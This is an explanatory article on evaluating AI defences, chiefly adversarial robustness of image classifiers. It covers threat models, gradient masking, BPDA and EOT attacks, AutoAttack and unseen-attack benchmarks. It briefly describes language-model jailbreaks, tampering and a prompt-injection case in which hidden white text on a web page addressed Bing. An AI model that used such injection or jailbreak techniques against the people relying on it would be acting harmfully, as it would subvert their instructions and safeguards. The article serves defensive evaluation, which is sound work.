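# Stress-testing AI defences: adaptive attacks, held-out attacks and how to report robustness

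## What it means to stress-test a defence

In AI safety and security, a defence is a change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to keep the model behaving safely or correctly under attack. Developers may train a model on examples of attacks, teach it to refuse certain requests, place a filter in front of it or, where anyone can download the model, try to make it resist retraining. Stress-testing a defence means attacking it under stated conditions and recording how often it fails. Failures are common. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, cites a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It adds that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, regularly misses failures before release.

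### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares them to optical illusions for machines. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint to see, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon.

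A jailbreak is text from a user that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to act against its developer's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an early, harmless case in which developers turned web browsing off with a short line in a model's instructions, and users turned it back on by typing another line.

In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) describes how Mark Riedl left a note for Microsoft's Bing on his academic profile page, in white text on a white background, where a search engine would read it but a human visitor would not. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed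 up for*, when companies were rapidly building language models into search engines and office software. The researchers thought this was happening without adequate guardrails.

A tampering attack changes a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its internal activations. Somebody who downloads an image classifier could retrain it on cat photographs labelled "dog" until it gets every cat wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a trivial attack on a classifier, and researchers on adversarial images never allowed it. Tampering matters for language models because the attacker may want information that the defence holds back, and retraining is one way to get it. Such an attacker need not care if the model's other abilities suffer.

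### Threat models, access and secrecy

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so testing one requires a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim "this model is robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The attacker's goal alone can change the test considerably. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but hardly at all about harmless programs flagged as malicious. A threat model also limits which attacks can refute a claim. If the developers claim that a classifier withstands pixel changes up to a certain size, fooling it with a larger change reveals something useful about the classifier but does not refute the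 claim.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and most of the literature uses something close to them:

- **White-box.** The attacker has the weights, can observe internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output.
- **Black-box with output scores.** The attacker can send any input and receives the scores that the model gives to each possible class or next word, but cannot look inside.
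- **Black-box with outputs only.** The attacker sees the final answer, such as the text of a reply, and nothing else.

None of these levels includes permission to change the model, so a threat model that covers tampering has to grant it separately.

A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box attackers under the same limits, but the reverse is not necessarily true. This is the usual reason for testing with more access than real attackers have. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) records the objection that some white-box tests, particularly those that manipulate a model's internal activations, are unrealistic and mostly useful as a development tool. The objection is reasonable for a model that its owner keeps behind an interface, but weak for a model whose weights are public, because every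 attacker then has white-box access.

Security engineers assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, even if the attacker has little access to the model. The rule dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied to AI, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that an attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies still knows what kind of filter the chatbot uses and how the developers trained that filter. A defence can still rely on a small secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, even if the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the system adds to every output does not, because anyone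 can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The last item is the attack budget, meaning the queries, training steps, computing time or human hours that the attacker may use. Nasr and colleagues assume a large one. A cipher is considered secure when breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure in this sense.

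### The worst case, and why a test only bounds it

With a threat model and a budget in place, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. Let *A* be the set of all attacks that the two allow. Let *S(d, a)* be the safety score of defence *d* under attack *a*, for example the share of forbidden requests that the model still declines. The robustness of the defence is the lowest score that any permitted attack can produce:

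$$R(d) = \min_{a \in A} S(d, a)$$

No one can compute this minimum for a realistic system, because *A* is far too large to search. A tester runs some finite set *T* of attacks from *A* and reports the lowest score among those. Every attack in *T* also belongs to *A*, so

$$\min_{a \in T} S(d, a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A} S(d, a)$$

and the reported figure is an upper bound on robustness. Suppose that a defence holds on 96% of requests against one attack and on 90% against another. Its robustness is then at most 90%. A third attack that leaves 40% standing pulls the bound down to 40%, whereas a third attack that leaves 99% standing changes nothing. Better attacks can lower the figure and can never raise it.

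For image classifiers the usual formula, which Carlini and colleagues give, counts errors instead of safety, so a maximum replaces the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image with true label *y*, *f* is the classifier, *L* measures how wrong its answer is, and *x′* ranges over all altered versions of the image within a distance ε. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may pick a different alteration for each image. Any test should allow the same freedom. If two attacks each break a different half of the targets, the defence scores 50% against either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who uses whichever one works on each target. "Attack" in the first formula should therefore mean a whole strategy, including the choice of method for each target.

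In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true risk and the risk that the attack reveals. A model has high obscurity if it has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. When they reran the original evaluation of one defence, PixelDefend, it kept 75% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, but under a stronger search its accuracy fell below 10%. For another defence, adversarial training, they could report only that the true accuracy was below the original 47%.

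A second gap is between the threat model and the real world. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that the images within distance ε of a photograph include only some of the images a person would recognise as the same thing. The paper constructs a simple classifier whose measured risk is zero, the best possible value, but whose true risk is one, the worst.

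Both gaps are probably larger for language models. Gradients can guide a search over images because pixels vary smoothly, but gradient methods work poorly on text because it comes in discrete units. Text also has no natural counterpart to ε, since any input might draw out a forbidden answer. Rando and colleagues report that people who write attacks by hand still outperform automated methods at finding the worst inputs.

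The inequality depends on correct scoring. Testers often use a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that many such set-ups count every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one. This mistake makes a defence look weaker than it is, so the reported figure may fall below the true minimum. If the sample of requests is small, the figure can also fall below the minimum by chance, so a result also needs a confidence interval.

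### Why a random split does not help

In ordinary machine learning, engineers shuffle their data, train on one part and measure errors on the rest. Both parts come from the same distribution and each example is independent of the others, so the measured error is an unbiased estimate of the error in use. Chance can make it too high or too low, but more test data shrinks the difference. Uesato and colleagues observe that a score measured under attack is biased towards overstating the model's robustness. Adding test images does not correct the bias from a weak attack.

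Suppose a developer collects 10,000 known jailbreaks, trains a filter on a random 8,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. A good result predicts how the filter will do on further jailbreaks gathered the same way. But a real attacker has no reason to limit himself to those. He can examine the finished filter and choose whatever distribution of inputs suits him. For language models, even the separation between training and test data is doubtful, because similar or identical passages may appear in several parts of a very large training set.

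The difference between a random input and a chosen one is easy to calculate for a simple model. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of *n* inputs by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, and the weights have average size *m*, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*. With 10,000 inputs, weights all of size 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the total moves by 10. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.1.

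Defences show the same pattern. In an experiment on handwritten digits by the same authors, a standard network misread 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on random noise of the same strength left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9% against the one attack they used.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it directly.

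The independence assumption also fails, because an attacker can resend an input that worked. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes a crude attack on a classifier that has a 2% error rate and receives 10,000 images. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then sends that image for the remaining 9,950. This raises the error rate to 99.51% without altering any image. To hold the rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. A low average failure rate may therefore offer much less protection than it seems to when a defence faces many users who can copy one another.

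### Held-out tests and adaptive tests

Two kinds of test address these problems, and they measure different things. A held-out test measures whether a defence generalises to attacks that differ in method, data, budget or optimiser (the algorithm that improves an attack step by step) from any the developers used to build or tune it. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if that attack was once the strongest known, because the developers have tuned the defence against it.

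An adaptive test uses an attack designed for the specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, wrote a new objective that a gradient search could make progress on, chose a method for optimising it, and repeated the process using what they learned from each attempt.

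An attack can be held out without being adaptive. For example, it might be a public method that the developers never used, run at its default settings. Such an attack may miss weaknesses in a randomised defence. Suppose a model adds random noise to its computation, and the noise ruins the gradients, so the gradient attack from training fails. A tester might then try a held-out attack that uses no gradients, but Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that randomised models were the most common cause of failure for gradient-free attacks. Both failures look like robustness. A tester who has studied the defence would know to average over many runs of the noise, and might then find adversarial examples that both attacks missed.

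Carlini and colleagues conclude that a test against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". That is right for a claim about the worst case, but it seems too severe when the question is whether a defence generalises. For example, developers may train a safeguard against a few kinds of retraining and want to know if it holds against others. A failure shows that it does not, without any custom-built attack. Success is harder to interpret, even in an adaptive test, because the most that any such evaluation can do, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

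## Attacks built to break image-classifier defences, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 hardly any paper that proposed a defence for image classifiers tested it with an adaptive attack. About a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by early 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Researchers attacked other people's published defences in three rounds of re-testing, which probably did much to raise the standard of testing. Most of the papers in the last round had included an adaptive attack, but every defence was still less robust than claimed.

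### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples, because they had had so little success in getting classifiers to label them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers, using three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but has to train a substitute on other data and hope that attacks on the substitute also work on the original.

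Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their authors believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger general-purpose attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

No detector withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One defence, which added a class for adversarial images to a handwritten-digit classifier, caught 98.5% of attacks not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image (the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values) rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

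Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The pixels near the border of MNIST images are almost always zero, and typical attacks change them. An attacker who knows this can leave the border alone. The researchers found no such difference between natural and adversarial images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

The most instructive case was a detector that runs the classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and searched for images that fooled both, but the detector still caught 60% of the results. They found that the detector's part of the function varied too widely in size for any fixed weighting to balance the two parts. They then sampled several fixed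 versions of the random network and looked for an image that fooled all of them, which worked 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. The detector was still the best of the ten defences, since on CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them.

### Gradient masking

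Gradient masking is a common cause of the obscurity that Uesato and colleagues described. The defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients, but the adversarial inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and one partially.

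"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" sorts the causes of unusable gradients into three kinds. Some defences contain an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others use fresh randomness on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group puts the image through a long loop of computation, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or explode.

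### Repairing a step that has no slope

To compute a gradient, software runs the image through the model to get an answer. It then works backward through the same operations, multiplying their slopes, to find how each pixel affects the answer. If there is only one path from the pixels to the answer, a single operation with a slope of zero makes the product zero.

Suppose an image is a single pixel with brightness *x*, between 0 and 1. A classifier computes the score 2.8 − 5*x* and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive. A defence rounds *x* to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. The image has *x* = 0.52, and the attacker may change it by at most 0.05.

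1. Rounding turns 0.52 into 0.5. The score is 2.8 − 2.5 = 0.3, so the label is "cat".
2. A pixel of 0.521 also rounds to 0.5 and gives the same score. The slope of the rounding step is 0, the gradient is −5 × 0 = 0, and a gradient attack stays at 0.52 however long it runs.
3. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass, but in the backward pass pretends that it returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1. The gradient becomes −5 × 1 = −5, so making the pixel brighter should lower the score.
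4. A step of 0.02 takes the pixel to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. A second step takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The score is now 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

Every value from 0.55 to 0.57 fools the defended classifier. Without the rounding, the pixel would have had to exceed 0.56. The defence therefore made this image slightly easier to attack, but an ordinary gradient attack would have failed, making the image look safe.

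Athalye and colleagues call the repair Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a classifier *f* and a preprocessing step *g* that roughly returns its input, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the real preprocessing on the current image, then takes the gradient of the bare classifier at the result. For other operations, the attacker picks a smooth function close to the original. Each step follows only an approximate gradient, so the attack often needs more steps. The researchers found that using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defence and did not work at all against another. The method also needs a good approximation, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against applying it indiscriminately to operations that lack a gradient.

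One of the ICLR defences, thermometer encoding, is similar to the rounding example. It writes each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps in the backward pass and cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in their tests, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

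### Averaging over randomness

If a defence applies a random transformation *t* to each image, an attacker wants an image that succeeds on average over the transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing *n* transformations and computing

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

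Averaging the slope over many random draws is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Suppose the true slope for some pixel is +1 and the defence's randomness adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. Averaging 100 draws cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.3, and the average has the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time.

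One of the ICLR defences resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers attacked it using a small set of fixed patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to run such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

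For defences with long loops, the researchers either searched over different variables that avoided the loop or used BPDA to skip it in the backward pass. Their one partial success was against one of these defences, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one a generative model can produce. Their attack on it worked 45% of the time.

### Checks that expose a faulty attack

Masking usually leaves signs in a paper's own results. Carlini and colleagues listed the main ones in a 2019 checklist, and most of the checks rest on simple logic about what a stronger attacker can do.

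A competent attack's success rate should rise with its budget, because every altered image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If the rate stays flat or falls while the model still classifies many images correctly, the attack's search is getting stuck.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. A large finite limit can also be used to check an attack. One defence in the 2020 re-tests, based on error-correcting codes, was reported to keep nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to half its full range. Its developers cited their curve of accuracy against attack size as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients. But changes that large can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. The classifier would then give every image the same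 answer and be right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes, so the original attack must have missed adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a numerically unstable sequence of functions at the end of the model and removed that sequence.

Gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones, since an attacker with the gradients also has everything the other attacker has. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two image by image, because averages can hide cases where only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Thermometer encoding failed a version of this check in its own paper, where a white-box attack left 80% accuracy but adversarial examples made on a different model left only 67%. For the same reason, an attack that takes many gradient steps should beat one that takes a single step, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples where a gradient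 search finds none.

Testers also need to check that an attack has run for enough steps. If doubling the steps raises the success rate, the original attack stopped too early.

These checks can show that an attack is faulty, but an attack that passes them may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to pass every check.

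### Thirteen defences with better evaluations

By 2020 most authors knew about masking, BPDA and EOT. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that leading conferences had accepted, each to illustrate a different idea, and did not drop any after seeing the results. They broke all thirteen using known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed that the re-tests were accurate. Because the selection was not random, the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general, but it is strong evidence that an adaptive test in a paper did not guarantee robustness.

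The table gives accuracy under attack for six of them on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, or 1% for the ensemble diversity defence.

| Defence | Idea | Authors' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer, which breaks up the gradient | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Match the outputs of many small classifiers to a code word | 57% | under 5% |
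| Ensemble diversity | Combine models that differ in their wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the image with random others | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Use one attack-trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

Some of the original attacks were badly tuned. The main attacks in the original evaluation of ensemble diversity ran for ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, which brought accuracy to 5% and, after several repeats, to zero. This result fits an earlier finding in *Adversarial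 Example Defenses* (2017) that combining weak defences does not stop an adaptive attacker.

Other papers had tested their defences with attacks that optimised the wrong objective. One such defence was asymmetrical adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to withstand their attacks because it looked sound. It uses a separate detector for each class to score how well an image fits that class, and its generative version predicts the class with the highest score. The original paper's attack was designed to raise the best score among the wrong classes, but a search can do that by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others.

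A known fix for an attack can fail for the same reason. Another defence measured how an image's class scores changed under random noise, and its developers had already tried EOT against it with little success. They had combined EOT with a standard attack, which produced images on which the classifier was abnormally confident, so the defence could detect them. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise as they searched. The detector caught none of the resulting images.

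Mixup inference is a milder case. Its base model kept 42.5% accuracy without the blending, and in the re-test the blending added about one percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues object to the evidence that the papers offered, but do not claim that all these ideas are worthless. They found, for example, that ME-Net's unusual training made its underlying classifier moderately robust.

Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that no automated tool can replace a hand-designed attack. AutoAttack, the automated suite that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), was tested on four of the same defences. It only partially succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Nasr and colleagues took the same approach to language-model defences in 2025.

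### Why adversarial training held up better

Two of the nine ICLR defences did not rely on masking, and both used adversarial training. One survived largely because it had claimed little, about 16% accuracy under a small budget. The other came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and kept over 70% under the same budget. They chose the model's weights θ to minimise the worst-case error given earlier for image classifiers:

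$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here *S* is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. During training, the software attacks each batch of images using projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with a random change from *S* for each image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back into *S* if it falls outside, and repeats the last two steps. It then updates the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly, and attacks the updated model on the next batch.

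A model trained against a single-step attack can learn to make its local gradients misleading, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples remain nearby. A many-step attack is harder to defeat this way. Mądry and colleagues tested their many-step attack, PGD, by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The restarts ended in many different places but at similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with much higher loss may exist.

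Their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy below the claimed figure, and noted that the original evaluation had already included all the checks for masked gradients that they recommend. The method adds nothing to the finished classifier that would block a gradient, such as rounding or fresh randomness, so a tester's attack must solve much the same problem as the attack used in training.

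Later defences lost the advantage of adversarial training when they trained against a weaker attack. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy in the re-test, while the same kind of network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. The attack used to train ME-Net did not average over the random deletions, so the model was probably never trained on the worst cases.

The success was limited, since the CIFAR-10 model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. It also applied only to the set *S* used in training, in which no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. An attack that changes a few pixels by more than that amount falls outside the set. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on these small changes gives limited robustness when the threat model measures distance differently.

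## Standard attack suites and unseen attack types for image classifiers

Building an attack by hand takes an expert's time, and defences tested against different attacks are hard to compare. Some researchers responded by assembling a fixed suite of strong attacks that anyone can run on almost any classifier. Others built unfamiliar types of attack and asked developers not to train against them.

### AutoAttack

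Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Most papers at the time relied on PGD or a weaker relative. PGD needs a well-chosen step size, and the loss it usually maximises, cross-entropy, can lose its gradient. AutoAttack combines four attacks with different weaknesses:

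- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It keeps the cross-entropy loss, which gave the best results against randomised defences.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss that a classifier cannot flatten by rescaling its outputs.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD looks for any successful change within the limit. It uses gradients but seems to work on some models that mask them.
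- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the classifier's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it directly.

APGD starts with steps twice as large as the permitted change, ε, so that it searches widely at first. It has fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. The only setting left is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. The other two attacks have few settings, and Croce and Hein kept these the same for every dataset and deterministic model.

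The new loss fixes a simple problem. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the first is correct. Cross-entropy converts the scores to probabilities, and the correct class gets about 67%. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability of the correct class becomes almost exactly 1 and the gradient is effectively zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

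$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator of the loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The denominator is the highest score overall minus the third-highest. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss, which is (2 − 3)/(3 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and (200 − 300)/(300 − 100) = −0.5 after it. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, trying the nine that score highest on the original image.

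An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On one model, APGD-CE left 89.48% accuracy and APGD-DLR left 0%, so a tester who ran only APGD-CE would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. The rule also helps when the attacks are about equally strong, because they succeed on different images. On another model, the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy, and the four together left 29.35%.

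Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and one handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the exception, the suite's result was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. For randomised defences, the suite averages 20 gradients at each step, and it measured accuracy more than 10 points below the reported figure in seven of nine cases.

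The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several defences that had been presented as the best available proved less robust. The attacks were not adapted to any particular defence, so much of the overstatement in these papers came from poor testing that a standard tool could have caught.

### RobustBench and its warning flag

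*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 evaluations, built on the AutoAttack suite. The team runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on the developers' figures. Each list on the leaderboard has a fixed threat model. The main CIFAR-10 list, for example, lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop when they process an image. These conditions exclude the usual sources of gradient masking. They also exclude some defences that might work, which Croce and colleagues accept because they value reliable figures over including more defences. The conditions do not exclude all masking, however. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found severe masking in models where every operation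 had a usable derivative.

AutoAttack covers some of these cases with a warning flag, which it raises if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. Such a gap is one of the signs of masking on the 2019 checklist. The researchers added the flag after studying a defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack cut this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once lowered accuracy to 7.40%. A flag means that the defence may need a purpose-built attack, but a model with no flag may need one too. RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, including attacks by outsiders.

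*VanillaBench* (2026) notes that the leaderboard lists only robust models, which makes it difficult to see how much a defence reduces accuracy. The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### Attack types absent from training

All of AutoAttack's attacks search within the same small distance of the original image, and most leading defences train on changes within that distance. A high AutoAttack score therefore gives little information about fog, warping or other changes outside it. Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested models on attack types absent from the models' training.

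The attacks included fog, snow, elastic warping and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. The attacker optimises the settings of an effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the direction each part of the image stretches. The changes can be easy to see, as long as the subject remains recognisable.

These effects have no common unit, so the researchers had to decide how much fog is comparable to how much warping. They calibrated each attack by how hard it was to defend against. On CIFAR-10, they doubled an attack's strength until a model trained against that same attack fell below 40% accuracy. They then picked six strengths for each attack and scored a model *M* against attack *A* as

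$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy at strength ε<sub>k</sub>. ATA is the accuracy that adversarial training against *A* can achieve. A score of 100 means the model does as well against an attack it has never seen as a model trained against that attack. The summary score, mUAR, is the average of these scores over six attacks.

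Two kinds of adversarial training served as baselines. L∞ training uses attacks that are limited in how much they may change any one pixel, while L2 training limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, L2 training raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7, a large gain against attacks that look quite different from the training attack. Training against both L∞ and L2 attacks used twice the computation and reached only 50.9.

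As the researchers trained models on larger L∞ changes, scores against L∞ attacks kept rising, but mUAR rose and then fell. One model trained on large changes scored 88.1 against L∞ attacks and 31.8 on the six unseen types. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would have kept increasing the training strength and made the model worse against the unseen types.

### The later version of ImageNet-UA

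In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark, called ImageNet-UA, with nineteen attacks. The eight test attacks include wood-grain rings, coloured polygons, pixelation, shifted colour bands, warping, snow and JPEG changes. Developers may tune their defences on the other eleven but not on these eight, and they must give the attacker access to gradients. The code for all nineteen is public, so keeping the test attacks out of tuning depends on developers following the rule.

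Each test attack comes in three strengths, and the researchers checked in a study with human viewers that images at the medium strength kept their meaning. The summary score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. Without optimisation, the effects reduced accuracy moderately, much as ordinary image corruption does. Only the optimised versions caused large drops, so a benchmark that applied random snow or fog would not have measured robustness to these attacks.

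The table gives accuracies in percent for five models. ResNet-50 is a standard classifier, and the ConvNeXt models are newer designs. The L∞ attack may change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

| Model and training | Ordinary images | L∞ attack | UA2 | Lowest and highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 to 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 to 23.9 |
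| ResNet-50, L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 to 39.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 to 39.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 to 47.9 |

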